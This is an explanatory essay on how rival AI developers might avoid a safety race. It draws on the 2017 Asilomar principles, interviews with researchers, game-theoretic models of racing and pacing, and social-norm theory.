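# Building a research culture that lets rival AI developers cooperate on safety

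## Why race avoidance was framed as a question of research culture

Race avoidance is the effort to keep competing AI developers from giving up safety to get ahead. The term is also the title of one of the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 statements that researchers, executives and academics agreed on in California in 2017. Today it mostly concerns frontier developers, the companies that build AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Competition between them over price or quality is ordinary business, but it becomes an AI race when they give up safety or care to get ahead. They usually do this through corner-cutting, which means skipping or weakening safety work to save time or money.

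Governments could try to prevent such a race with laws, treaties or inspections. Some people who discussed the Asilomar principles in 2017 started instead with the habits and loyalties of researchers. They thought teams would cooperate on safety only once cooperation was normal in the field's culture.

### How the principles came about

In January 2017, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology, held the Beneficial AI 2017 conference at the Asilomar conference grounds. IIIM, an Icelandic research institute whose director attended, counted 150 participants. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists talks or panels with Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. *Participants & Attendees* (Future of Life Institute, 2017) identifies Altman as president of the start-up investor Y Combinator and a co-founder of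 OpenAI, and Amodei as a research scientist at OpenAI. The meeting that produced the principles therefore included people who later ran rival companies, Altman at OpenAI and Amodei at Anthropic.

The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the conference organisers developed the principles. They reviewed published reports on the opportunities and threats of AI, compiled a long list of views on how to manage the technology, and reduced it to draft principles by looking for overlap. They revised the drafts heavily after surveying attendees before the conference. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the drafts and sometimes wrote several competing versions of one principle. The organisers then surveyed all attendees on every version and kept only those that at least 90% supported.

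Such a high threshold favours general wording. *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (Slate Star Codex, 2017), an attendee's account, describes most of the drafts as "generic platitudes" and reports hearing that people at some tables rolled their eyes at them while people at others nearly came to blows.

Two of the 23 principles in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) deal with relations between developers. Principle 4, Research Culture, calls for "a culture of cooperation, trust, and transparency" among AI researchers and developers. Principle 5, Race Avoidance, reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." (Principle 18 also mentions a race, but in autonomous weapons.) The list has 5,720 signatures but no enforcement. Gizmodo, a technology news site, pointed out in 2017 that a developer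 could violate any of the principles without consequences.

Principle 4 also does not specify what the cooperation is for. Ariel Conn, who ran the institute's communications, interviewed researchers and ethicists about the principles that year. *Safe Artificial Intelligence May Start with Collaboration* (Conn, 2017) observed that the wording does not separate cooperation on safety from cooperation on building AI in general. Rivals can have good reason to cooperate on safety while refusing to build AI together.

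### Two teams and a release date

In an invented case, two teams, Alder and Birch, each have a new model nearly ready for sale. Three more months of testing might reveal a dangerous fault. If one team tests and the other releases early, the early one wins most of the customers. If both test, they release together and split the market with sound products. If both skip the tests, they split the market in the same way, but their products may do harm.

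Both teams prefer testing together to skipping together. Yet if Alder thinks only of its sales, it gains by skipping the tests no matter what Birch does. If Birch tests, Alder arrives first, and if Birch skips, Alder at least keeps up. The same is true for Birch. This is a collective action problem, in which each party's best choice for itself leaves all of them worse off than if they had cooperated. Political scientists and lawyers at Asilomar worried about an extreme version. Slate Star Codex summarised their concern that if two teams are equally close to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and the first to arrive gains an enormous advantage, both will probably skip safety testing.

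Now suppose engineers at both companies think that no decent person releases an untested model, and expect their counterparts to think so too. They have a social norm, a rule people follow because they expect others to follow it and to think they should follow it too. If Alder's managers release an untested model, they now face a risk that the earlier calculation left out, because staff may protest or leave and customers may hear why.

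An institution, meaning a lasting organisation or set of rules that people rely on when they deal with one another, would give the norm a settled form. It might be a joint testing body that receives both models and tells each team when the other's has arrived. Such a body would also help with shared expectations, which are what developers believe about each other's conduct and about each other's beliefs. Alder may be willing to wait but still release early because it thinks Birch is about to, or because it thinks Birch suspects Alder of planning to.

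Beliefs of this kind can be badly wrong. Slate Star Codex retold a story from one of the talks, in which a postdoctoral researcher hid their AI safety work from a professor and later learned that the professor was secretly doing the same. A conference where prominent people applaud safety research in front of one another can correct such mistakes. The blogger thought Asilomar had done this very well, creating common knowledge of an agreement "in a way not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed". But applauding is a much smaller sacrifice than Alder's three months of lost sales.

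### Culture first, and before anyone is winning

Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University who attended the conference and signed the principles, told Conn in *Patrick Lin Interview* (2017) that Race Avoidance (principle 5) belonged with research culture (principle 4). He said that competition is good and an arms race is bad, but that to get people to cooperate "you've got to develop the culture first".

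The argument is that avoiding a race requires competitors to cooperate, and that they cooperate when they share a culture in which people expect it of them. Such a culture needs a community of people who see themselves as members of one profession. Lin said AI had no such community, only "a Frankenstein-stitching together of various communities": programmers, engineers, roboticists, and data scientists, whose own field was hard to define.

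Lin compared them with lawyers, architects, teachers and civil engineers. Those professions have required training, and licences or certificates, so it is clear who belongs and whom a code of ethics covers. Anyone who can write code is in effect a programmer, whether at Google or in a parent's basement. Conn asked whether the other professions were simply older. Partly, Lin answered, and standards might come to AI with time, but the work draws by its nature on statistics, psychology and politics as well as programming, and people that different are hard to pull together. (Six years later *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) described a budding conflict of identity between people most worried about AI's present harms and people most worried about its future risks.)

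Two of these steps are weaker than they look. Lawyers and doctors are cohesive partly because governments enforce licensing, so the comparison supports building rules and culture together at least as well as it supports building culture first. The whole field also may not need to cohere. If only a handful of companies can build the most capable models, an understanding among them might be enough.

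Lin did not expect norms to be enough either. Lin told Conn that they were better than nothing, but that a world relying mainly on them should expect "a rough ride". Lin gave Gizmodo the example of the Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel landmines and which the United States had never joined. According to Lin, the country had complied anyway, at least "so far", because global condemnation would have been damaging. The reporter was less hopeful about companies, suggesting that a firm earning record profits from a dangerous system might decide it could live with condemnation.

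Joshua Greene, a psychologist and philosopher at Harvard, drew on the "veil of ignorance" in *Joshua Greene Interview* (Conn, 2017). This idea, from the philosopher John Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi, is that a fair arrangement is one you would choose without knowing which person in it you were going to be. In 2017 nobody knew which company or country would first build very powerful AI, so everyone could sincerely agree that it should serve the common good. Whoever built it first might feel differently, so norms, expectations and institutions needed to be in place "before anyone has a strong incentive to do otherwise".

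This is the best reason for starting with culture, because a culture can begin to form while there is still nothing to enforce. But a promise made when it is easy to keep is poor evidence of what the person will do later, as Greene acknowledged in the remark about feeling differently. The veil may also have been thinner than Greene supposed. Within weeks of that interview, *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017) reported signs that a race might already be under way and quoted Musk saying that companies "kind of have to race" or their competitors would crush them. A speaker introducing the Future of Life Institute's podcast has since described AI development as a "mad race between giant corporations".

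Greene also called corner-cutting "an act of selfishness", and said the only reason to race at the expense of safety is the belief that you will get a disproportionate share of the benefits. But Alder might expect no such gain and still skip the tests because it fears what Birch will do. An appeal to conscience will not do much to ease that fear, but reliable information about Birch might.

### Who would follow the principle, and how

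Everyone whom Conn interviewed about Research Culture agreed with it. Their doubts were about carrying it out.

Susan Craw, a computer scientist at Robert Gordon University in Scotland, thought the race avoidance principle could work better in universities, which do not compete for advantage as companies do. In the Future of Life Institute's *Susan Craw Interview*, she said that race avoidance would be difficult to police "except, I suppose, by people accepting the principle", and that much would depend on who else was in the field. For example, if Alder and Birch come to trust each other and a third team appears that shares none of their habits, both again face a rival they have no reason to trust.

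Susan Schneider, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, worried about countries and corporations with a stake in secrecy. Norms work through other people's opinions, and people can't disapprove of a breach they never see. Schneider told Conn in *Susan Schneider Interview* (2017) that regulators within one country could deal with those who resisted, much as the US Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines before they go on sale. Schneider didn't have "the slightest idea" how to put the principles into effect across borders, but thought it was still worth setting norms that others would feel they had to follow. The guest list supported this concern. Slate Star Codex noted that most participants were American or European and lacked comparable contacts among AI researchers in China and Russia.

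John Havens directed an ethics initiative at the IEEE, a professional association of engineers that also writes technical standards. In *John C. Havens Interview* (Conn, 2017), he praised the sentiment of Research Culture and then asked, "How do you do it?" He said the next sentence should name a step. His own modest suggestion was that engineers and the people who review their work should tell each other what information they need. He had met an engineer stuck on a review form that asked whether a robot could have a military use, since the truthful answer would be yes even for a shovel.

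Havens also doubted that responsibility could rest with individual designers and builders. An engineer with moral reservations about an order could "either whistleblow or quit", so the whole organisation had to be responsible. He was more optimistic about safety work, arguing that a team that studies how people will actually live with its product will build a better one and earn their trust. If so, Alder loses less by testing than it fears. That is plausible for faults that buyers care about, such as Havens's example of a car that harvests data about the driver's body, but much less plausible for a rare disaster whose victims are mostly not customers.

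Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, whose three founders had all spoken at Asilomar, as CSER (2017) reported, gave the most optimistic answer. He told Conn that AI research already had "quite remarkable norms" of cooperation, trust and transparency. He pointed to its lively conferences, joint projects between universities, companies and non-profit groups, and bloggers who called out bad practice. Companies' commitment to open publication seemed to be growing into a norm that put pressure on more secretive firms. Skilled researchers were scarce, so they could make demands of their employers about openness and choice of project as well as "salary and snacks". Avin proposed discussing long-term risks with researchers, including those still in training, until they felt responsible enough to hold employers and colleagues to good practice.

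This partly answers both Lin and Havens. It identifies shared norms in a field that Lin thought too fragmented to have them, and it gives engineers an option short of quitting, which is to bargain. But the evidence is for openness rather than restraint. Publishing can bring a company prestige and recruits more directly than delaying a release can, and the leading companies have since become far less open anyway. Researchers have this bargaining power only while their skills are scarce, and it helps safety only if enough of them use it for that purpose.

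In *Getting democracy wrong* (2024), Gwendolyn Blue and Mél Hogan object to the approach itself. They compare the 2017 meeting with one at the same site in 1975, where biologists drew up safety guidelines for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. Both were gatherings of invited experts, and both, they argue, let the people who develop a technology set the terms on which everyone else debates it. They also don't think cooperation is healthy in itself, since conflict also plays a part in making good policy. They are writing about cooperation between industry and policymakers, but their point also applies to rival developers, because those who trust one another enough to delay a release together could also stand together against a regulator.

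The 2017 interviews left open whether a research culture can hold back a team that would gain by breaking its norms, and whether such a culture can form in time. Lin thought the culture would be very hard to build, and Greene wanted it in place before anyone had a reason to defect, but neither estimated how long building it would take or how long the field had.

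## Why developers who want safety may still race

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause in AI development if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) open *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask why coordination should be so hard if both men mean what they say.

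Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, describes two situations in which developers who want safety may still race. In the first, they race because they lack confidence in each other, which a culture of trust might provide. In the second, they would race even if they trusted each other completely.

### Two games that look alike

In another version of the example of Alder and Birch, the two teams with a model nearly ready for sale, releasing an untested model carries some risk of scandal. Being first to market with a doubtful model is therefore worth slightly less than sharing the market with a sound one. Alder's payoffs might look like this, and Birch's are the mirror image.

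| | Birch tests | Birch skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder tests** | R = 10 | S = 0 |
| **Alder skips the tests** | T = 8 | P = 4 |

By convention, R stands for the reward for joint care, S for the sucker's payoff, T for temptation and P for the punishment for joint carelessness.

Let p be the probability, in Alder's eyes, that Birch will test. Testing then earns Alder pR + (1 − p)S on average, and skipping earns pT + (1 − p)P. Testing is at least as good when

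p(R − T) ≥ (1 − p)(P − S).

The left side is what Alder gains by matching a careful rival, weighted by the chance of having one. The right side is what it loses by being careful alone. If R is greater than T and P is greater than S, the condition becomes

p ≥ (P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T)).

With the numbers in the table, this gives 4/(4 + 2), or two thirds. Alder will therefore skip the tests if it thinks Birch is only 60% likely to test, although both teams would be better off if both tested. Birch will reason the same way and skip them too, and each will take the other's behaviour as proof that its suspicion was justified. This is an assurance game, in which each side does better by taking care if it is confident enough that the other will too.

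The confidence Alder needs depends on the payoffs. If the payoff from joint carelessness, P, fell from 4 to 1, Alder would have less to lose by testing alone, and the confidence needed would drop to one third.

If T is 12, as in the original story with no scandal to fear, skipping the tests yields 12 rather than 10 if Birch tests, and 4 rather than 0 if it doesn't. Testing is therefore the worse choice at any value of p. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by being careless, whatever the other does.

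Expectations alone can therefore secure cooperation only in the assurance game. Conferences and joint statements that only persuade Alder of Birch's good intentions raise p, but in a prisoner's dilemma a higher p doesn't lead Alder to cooperate. A culture can also change the payoffs. Suppose that a company loses 3 points through resignations and bad press after any careless release. T falls from 12 to 9 and P from 4 to 1, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game with a threshold of one half. A weaker norm that took away only 1 point would leave T at 11, and the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma.

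Trust can also make a team less careful. Suppose joint carelessness is so disastrous that each team would rather be the only careful one (R = 10, T = 12, S = 2 and P = 0). Alder then tests only if it thinks Birch is at most 50% likely to test. If it trusts Birch more than that, it expects to do better by skipping the tests.

The remarks at Davos do not show which game the companies are playing, because players in all of these games prefer joint care to joint carelessness. It would be more revealing to know whether a developer would race if it were free to and were sure that its rivals would hold back. People who favour racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, assume that it would. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes their view as a prisoner's dilemma but disputes the payoffs, arguing that racing raises several kinds of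 risk, may bring smaller benefits than supporters think, and makes opponents more likely to race too. If that is right, some developers may be racing because they have misjudged T, the payoff from racing while rivals hold back, and evidence about the risks would help them more than evidence about their rivals.

### Five ways to make care pay

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield analyzed the same choice in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), while all three were at OpenAI. They identified five factors that make cooperation more likely, one for each quantity in the game. Most of the examples below come from OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019).

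| Factor | Effect in the game | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | p rises | Companies disclose how much they spend on safety |
| Shared upside | R rises | Good safety norms, set early, prevent failures and misuse |
| Low exposure | S rises | EU law demands lead-free solder, so a firm that complies has little to fear from one that doesn't |
| Low advantage | T falls | A USB connector that departs from the standard fits few devices |
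| Shared downside | P falls | After the Three Mile Island accident, the US nuclear industry set up its own body to evaluate plants |

The first factor is the only one about expectations and the only one that is useless by itself in a prisoner's dilemma. Manufacturers cooperate because of the law in the solder example and because of technical compatibility in the USB example. Neither reason requires them to trust each other or share values.

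Askell and colleagues treat the five factors as interdependent, though. If Birch's payoffs change so that testing suits it better, Alder has reason to trust it more. If Birch visibly trusts Alder more, Alder should trust Birch more in return. Distrust can build in the same way. They add that a little forgiveness stops one error or misreading from making trust collapse.

They propose four strategies. The first is to promote accurate beliefs about the dangers of AI and about how widely rivals share the concern. They say the Asilomar principles can steady expectations in this way, though they call such statements "admittedly still abstract". The second is joint research on problems such as safety testing, which gives companies useful results and lets them see what the others are working on. The third is to open more of AI development to oversight, preferably gradually, so that nobody risks much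 at any one stage. The last is to attach rewards and penalties to safety standards, ranging from praise and criticism to fines and early access to new computing hardware.

Askell and colleagues also ask why drug companies, which gain a great deal by reaching the market first, do not race to the bottom on safety. They answer that regulation, liability and customers together penalize carelessness enough to raise minimum safety to an acceptable level. They thought all three pressures were weaker in AI, since buyers and regulators could not easily judge how safe a system was and much of the harm might fall on third parties. Their case for cooperation between companies rests partly on that weakness, so it does not show that cooperation could replace the law where the law works.

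### How teams trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that can choose how much safety to give up, whereas Alder can only test or not test. Later work on AI races most often starts from this model, which was written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

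A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that a disaster hits all the competitors equally, because each gets zero. So every team has reason to want safety, but may still give up some of it to win.

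The simplest case is the one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Suppose one of n teams shaves a sliver off its safety. Its chance of winning rises by the size of the sliver divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. Against that, the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that event a disaster is now more likely by the size of the sliver. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

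s = µ / (e × n),

or at complete safety if that comes to more than 1.

Suppose µ, which measures how much talent counts in the race relative to recklessness, is 2. Two teams with maximum enmity then choose complete safety. With five such teams, the safety level s falls to 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. Halving the five teams' enmity raises s to 0.8 and lowers the chance of disaster to 20%. A larger µ also increases safety.

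Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. A research culture can do this separately from raising p. Teams with low enmity mind losing less, so they can be careful even if they expect their rivals to cut corners. In 2017, Joshua Greene hoped that everyone might sincerely agree to use AI for the common good, which would count as lower enmity in this model.

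Surprisingly, the risk of disaster in the model is always lowest when no team knows anything about capability, including its own. With two teams, maximum enmity and µ still at 2, the formulas give a risk of zero in that case, 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if everyone knows everyone's. A team that learns it is weak takes risks to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay in front. But if enmity and µ are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. Extra teams can also reduce the danger when each knows only its own capability and µ is high, since a weak and therefore reckless team is then less likely to win.

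Taken at face value, this is awkward for anyone who wants a culture of transparency. Armstrong and colleagues themselves warn that secrecy about capabilities can make it harder to build trust.

### When pacing is worth more than racing

The teams in that model choose only once, but real developers choose again with every new AI system, and this can make testing worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that, in the version with T at 12, Alder and Birch each release a system every year, and both will skip the tests for good once either has skipped them. By skipping, Alder gains 2 points this year (12 instead of 10) but loses 6 in every later year (4 instead of 10). Testing is the better choice for Alder as long as it values next year's points at least a quarter as much as this year's.

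In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia apply this kind of reasoning to pacing, or deliberately slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up. They finished the paper in September 2026, the same month that several heads of AI companies called for pacing.

In the model, two firms choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing at full speed). A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research or of society's readiness, rises at a steady speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The chance of disaster per unit of time, called the hazard, stays the same or grows as the more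 capable firm moves further above the threshold.

Three more symbols describe the profits:

- α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits.
- β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. It is smaller than α, so both firms earn more when they advance together.
- r is the discount rate, which is high when firms are impatient.

Suppose the firms are level with each other and exactly at the threshold. If both race, their profits grow at the rate α − β. If both pace, moving at speed g along the threshold, profits grow at only g(α − β). Pacing therefore costs them growth of (1 − g)(α − β), and in exchange it removes the hazard. Because the hazard of a race can change as the race goes on, Fudenberg and Koh convert it into an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing worth exactly as much. Joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing when

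effective hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

In one of their examples, α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 1/2 and the effective hazard is 0.9. The hazard is above the cutoff of 0.5, so pacing is better, worth 0.40 to each firm per unit of current profit compared with 0.34 for racing.

That does not guarantee that the firms will pace. A second cutoff, (1 − g)α, applies to a firm with a small lead whose rival will race regardless. If this firm slows to the threshold, both firms stay safe until the rival catches up. But it loses growth at the full rate α, and the rival doesn't slow down to offset that loss. In the example, the second cutoff is 1, so at an effective hazard of 0.9 it is not worthwhile for the firm to slow down alone.

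The two cutoffs divide risk into three regions. Between the cutoffs, pacing and racing are both stable, because each firm will pace if it expects the other to pace and race if it expects the other to race. This is the assurance game again, now played over time. Above the upper cutoff, permanent racing is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing down even if its rival doesn't.

Below the lower cutoff, the firms cannot sustain pacing because both prefer to race, and even complete trust in each other would not slow them down. Their choice may be wrong for society, since firms in the model consider only the profits they would lose in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace more readily if they took some of society's losses into account. A professional culture might have that effect by making managers and staff care about people who are not customers or shareholders.

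Patience and faster progress on safety both favour pacing. With a constant hazard, raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the two cutoffs in the example from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.4, because a firm that keeps to the threshold then falls less far short of what it could have achieved by racing. On this account, better safety research makes restraint easier as well as making AI safer.

A higher hazard also favours pacing, but only if the firms can respond to each other. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which the players keep going however large the catastrophe would be, because fear of coming second outweighs the value of waiting. A player who holds back alone in such a race still suffers if a rival's system fails. Making the danger look worse therefore won't reliably stop a race unless restraint by one side leads to restraint by the other.

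Firms are also more likely to race when capability is already far above the safety threshold, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean a long period of lost growth and continued danger. Some of these firms would have paced themselves if capability had started closer to the threshold. This supports Greene's view that norms should be in place before anyone has a strong reason to break them.

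### Why hidden progress undermines pacing

In the middle region, each firm can keep the other pacing by threatening to race permanently after any breach. The threat works only if firms notice breaches. AI companies often have stronger models in-house than the ones they sell, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay, L, between building a model and releasing it, during which the rival can't see the model.

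A firm that secretly races during the delay builds a lead of L(1 − g), and its rival responds too late to take that lead away. In the middle region, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. With the numbers above and a constant hazard of 0.9, Fudenberg and Koh's formula puts the limit at about 0.6 units of time. Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails however short the delay is, and above the upper cutoff it survives any delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by letting an independent outside evaluator track their internal progress.

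Fudenberg and Koh's model implies that firms should see more of each other's capabilities, while Armstrong and colleagues' model implies that they are safest knowing nothing. These results mostly don't conflict, because the two models define capability differently. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, luck determines capability before the race. A team that learns its rivals' capabilities knows how close they are but not how they are behaving, and because every team sets its safety level only once, none can reward restraint or respond to a breach. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, capability is the sum of a firm's past speeds, so seeing it reveals whether the firm has kept to the pace, and its rival can still respond.

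A single disclosure may reveal both whether a developer has kept its promise and how close it is to its rivals. A report that Birch has kept its promise could also show Alder that Birch is only weeks behind. An evaluator might avoid some of this problem by confirming that a developer is within an agreed limit without publishing how strong its models are.

Fudenberg and Koh found a further complication with transparency in *Racing to Ruin*, their earlier model from July 2026. In that model, stopping is permanent, a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped, and each firm fears that the rival may be a type that never stops. For two firms that might stop at the same moment, the condition has the same form as the threshold for Alder and Birch, but T is now the value of waiting for proof that the rival has stopped before stopping oneself. Faster detection reduces what a firm loses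 by waiting, so it raises T.

With their illustrative numbers, R is 10, P is about 1.2 and S is about 0.7. If news of a stop takes an average of four units of time to arrive, T is about 4.1, and a firm will stop if it thinks its rival is at least 7% likely to be reasonable. If the news takes two units, T rises to about 5.5 and the threshold to nearly 9%. Two firms that each put the likelihood at 8% would therefore both stop under the slower monitoring but race under the faster. Such a firm would find it worthwhile to stop first and rely on the other to follow only if the average delay fell to roughly half a unit. A modest improvement in monitoring can therefore do harm even when a large one would help. The thresholds are low here because racing is so much worse than stopping, and they would be higher with a less dangerous technology.

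### One lab's restraint against a common rule

Unlike these models, the one in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by Texas A&M University economist Li Gan, includes a timeline. It follows three AI companies during a "takeoff" that begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides what share of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

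| Scenario | Share spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One company cuts to 0.06%, the others respond | 35% (the other two) | – | 57% |
| Arriving early no longer helps to win the market | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| A common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

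The numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates of real risk. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, and set the strength of competition in the model to match. The model is more useful for comparing policies under one set of assumptions than for predicting what any policy would achieve.

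Gan separates two forces that drive the race. The first is the contest for the market, which a company is more likely to win if it arrives early, even though the industry as a whole gains nothing from who wins. The second is the shared hazard, since each of the three companies counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates. Both can be measured by how much a month's delay must reduce the hazard to be worth accepting. Under a common rule, the required reduction is 0.25%, just enough to offset the loss from waiting. For a racing company, it is about 8.3%, of which the contest accounts for 7.5 points and the shared hazard for 0.5.

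The contest appears to account for most of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule, but its share depends on whether it or the shared hazard is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap, while removing it after the shared hazard accounts for only 39%. The average is 65%, and it drops to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. Each force amplifies the other, so a reform that dealt with either one would have a large effect.

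If one company alone cuts its research to the level the common rule would set, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and risk falls only 27% as much as it would if the rule bound everyone. Gan concludes that companies would not keep a voluntary pledge to slow down, because each signatory would gain by speeding up again.

Fudenberg and Koh show that mutual restraint can hold without any outside authority. Their result seems to conflict with Gan's because the two models give companies different options. In Gan's model, each company chooses one research share and keeps it for the whole takeoff, so it can't punish a rival's cheating by speeding up. Gan acknowledges this limit. The model is probably too pessimistic about companies that can watch each other closely, but it may be about right for those that can't.

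Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 and which provides for safety controls and audits but no limit on speed. In the model, the accord does not slow the race. If audits led every company to raise its safety share from 5% to 25%, the companies would raise capability research from 50% to 75% in response, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4.1%. The 21-point drop without a speed rule would still be well worth having, but the result is a warning that companies may offset part of any gain in safety by going faster.

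Complete openness does much better. If every company published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, so the contest would end. Each company's research would also advance all the others, so each would bear all the danger it added, and all three would voluntarily slow to the pace of the common rule. This gives some theoretical support to the norm of open publication that Shahar Avin praised in 2017. As Gan acknowledges, real publication falls well short of this ideal. Companies publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. Askell and colleagues add that developers should not share some findings at all, for security reasons. Partial openness could preserve most of the contest and still make discoveries available to the least careful developer.

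### What the models leave out

All of these models assume that the players agree on how dangerous the technology is, but frontier developers disagree about this. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a firm that puts the effective hazard at 0.9 wants to pace, and one that puts it at 0.3 wants to race. The first firm could trust the second to be honest and still expect it to race. Firms that disagree in this way need shared evidence about risk. Askell and colleagues had already listed mistaken views of risk among the obstacles to cooperation.

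The newer models also leave out corner-cutting. In Gan's model and in Fudenberg and Koh's, firms choose how fast to go, but safety work proceeds at a fixed rate they don't control. In practice, the companies fund much of that work, and one that keeps to an agreed speed could quietly underfund its safety team. Armstrong and colleagues' model lets teams cut safety, but each team makes only one decision. None of the models covers a developer that can cheat on both speed and safety, year after year, against rivals who see part of what it does.

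These models also simplify by treating the players as equals. Gan's companies are identical, and Fudenberg and Koh give their two firms the same profits and top speed even when one starts ahead. Stafford and Trager (2022) examined rivals at different levels, with competition between great powers in mind. They found that a leader can sometimes persuade a laggard to hold back by sharing other technology with it. When the rewards of winning are high, this works only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small, because the laggard must be able to credibly threaten to resume racing if the leader breaks the deal. An agreement that suits two close competitors may not benefit a third company well behind them.

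The models also include a first-mover advantage, which Askell and colleagues admit may not exist. Companies that enter a market late can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and in some industries they have done better than the leader. If AI turned out to be like those industries, developers would have less reason to race.

Askell and colleagues also acknowledge that the two-by-two game simplifies a great deal. In practice, companies can take more or less care over safety. A company may neglect safety without ever deciding to, because it failed to foresee the results, and its rivals may be unable to tell whether it has broken a vague agreement. The researchers assume that companies care only about profit, which they don't believe, to study the worst case. They warn that describing companies this way can be self-fulfilling, and a manager who comes to believe that every rival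 is in a prisoner's dilemma does have a reason to race.

The largest omission, for anyone interested in research culture, is that the models take the players' attitudes as given. They represent trust as a number, p, and hostility as another, e. In the results, these numbers can matter a great deal in the middle region of risk and hardly at all outside it. But a company is made up of researchers, managers and investors who may want different things, and the models don't explain how enough of them would come to expect restraint from one another.

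## How a norm of restraint forms among researchers

A developer's confidence that its rivals will take care has to come from somewhere. Cristina Bicchieri, a philosopher who studies social norms, traces it to what the members of a group expect of one another. Bicchieri's *The Grammar of Society* gives four conditions for a norm to exist. For a rule against releasing untested AI models, they would be roughly these:

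- **Contingency:** enough researchers know the rule and know that it applies to releases of this kind.
- **Empirical expectations:** they expect enough of the others to follow it.
- **Normative expectations:** they believe that enough of the others think they ought to follow it.
- **Conditional preference:** they prefer to follow the rule as long as those expectations hold.

The last condition separates a social norm from a moral conviction. Bicchieri imagines asking a habitually truthful person whether they would keep telling the truth in a world where everyone else lied. Someone who says that would be stupid has been following a social norm, perhaps without knowing it. An engineer at Alder, one of the two invented teams, could likewise ask whether they would keep testing if everyone else had stopped. If the answer is no, Alder's restraint depends on what its engineers believe about other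 companies.

Bicchieri argues that we need social norms where interests conflict but everyone could gain by cooperating, as in a prisoner's dilemma. A norm turns such a game into a coordination game, in which people want above all to do as the others do. But anyone who stops expecting enough of the others to comply goes back to playing the original game selfishly. So a single well-known breach can do harm beyond its direct effects, because it gives every other developer a reason to doubt the rest.

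Bicchieri stresses that people often follow norms automatically, when something about a situation reminds them of a rule, and not only because they fear punishment. She mentions Italian beach posters that ask sailors not to pollute "your" sea and Swedish appeals that speak of "our" environment. People are more likely to weigh costs and benefits consciously when the stakes are high and others will hold them to account. An engineer may therefore run the usual safety tests out of habit, while a board choosing a release date will probably weigh the consequences.

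### Why a popular norm can fail

Researchers can privately approve of restraint without it becoming a norm. Bicchieri describes a society where bribing officials is illegal and many people personally condemn corruption, yet bribery is common and tolerated. Knowing that someone condemns bribery isn't enough to predict whether they will pay a bribe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms*, people act on their beliefs about what is right only when they both prefer to conform if others do and believe that others will.

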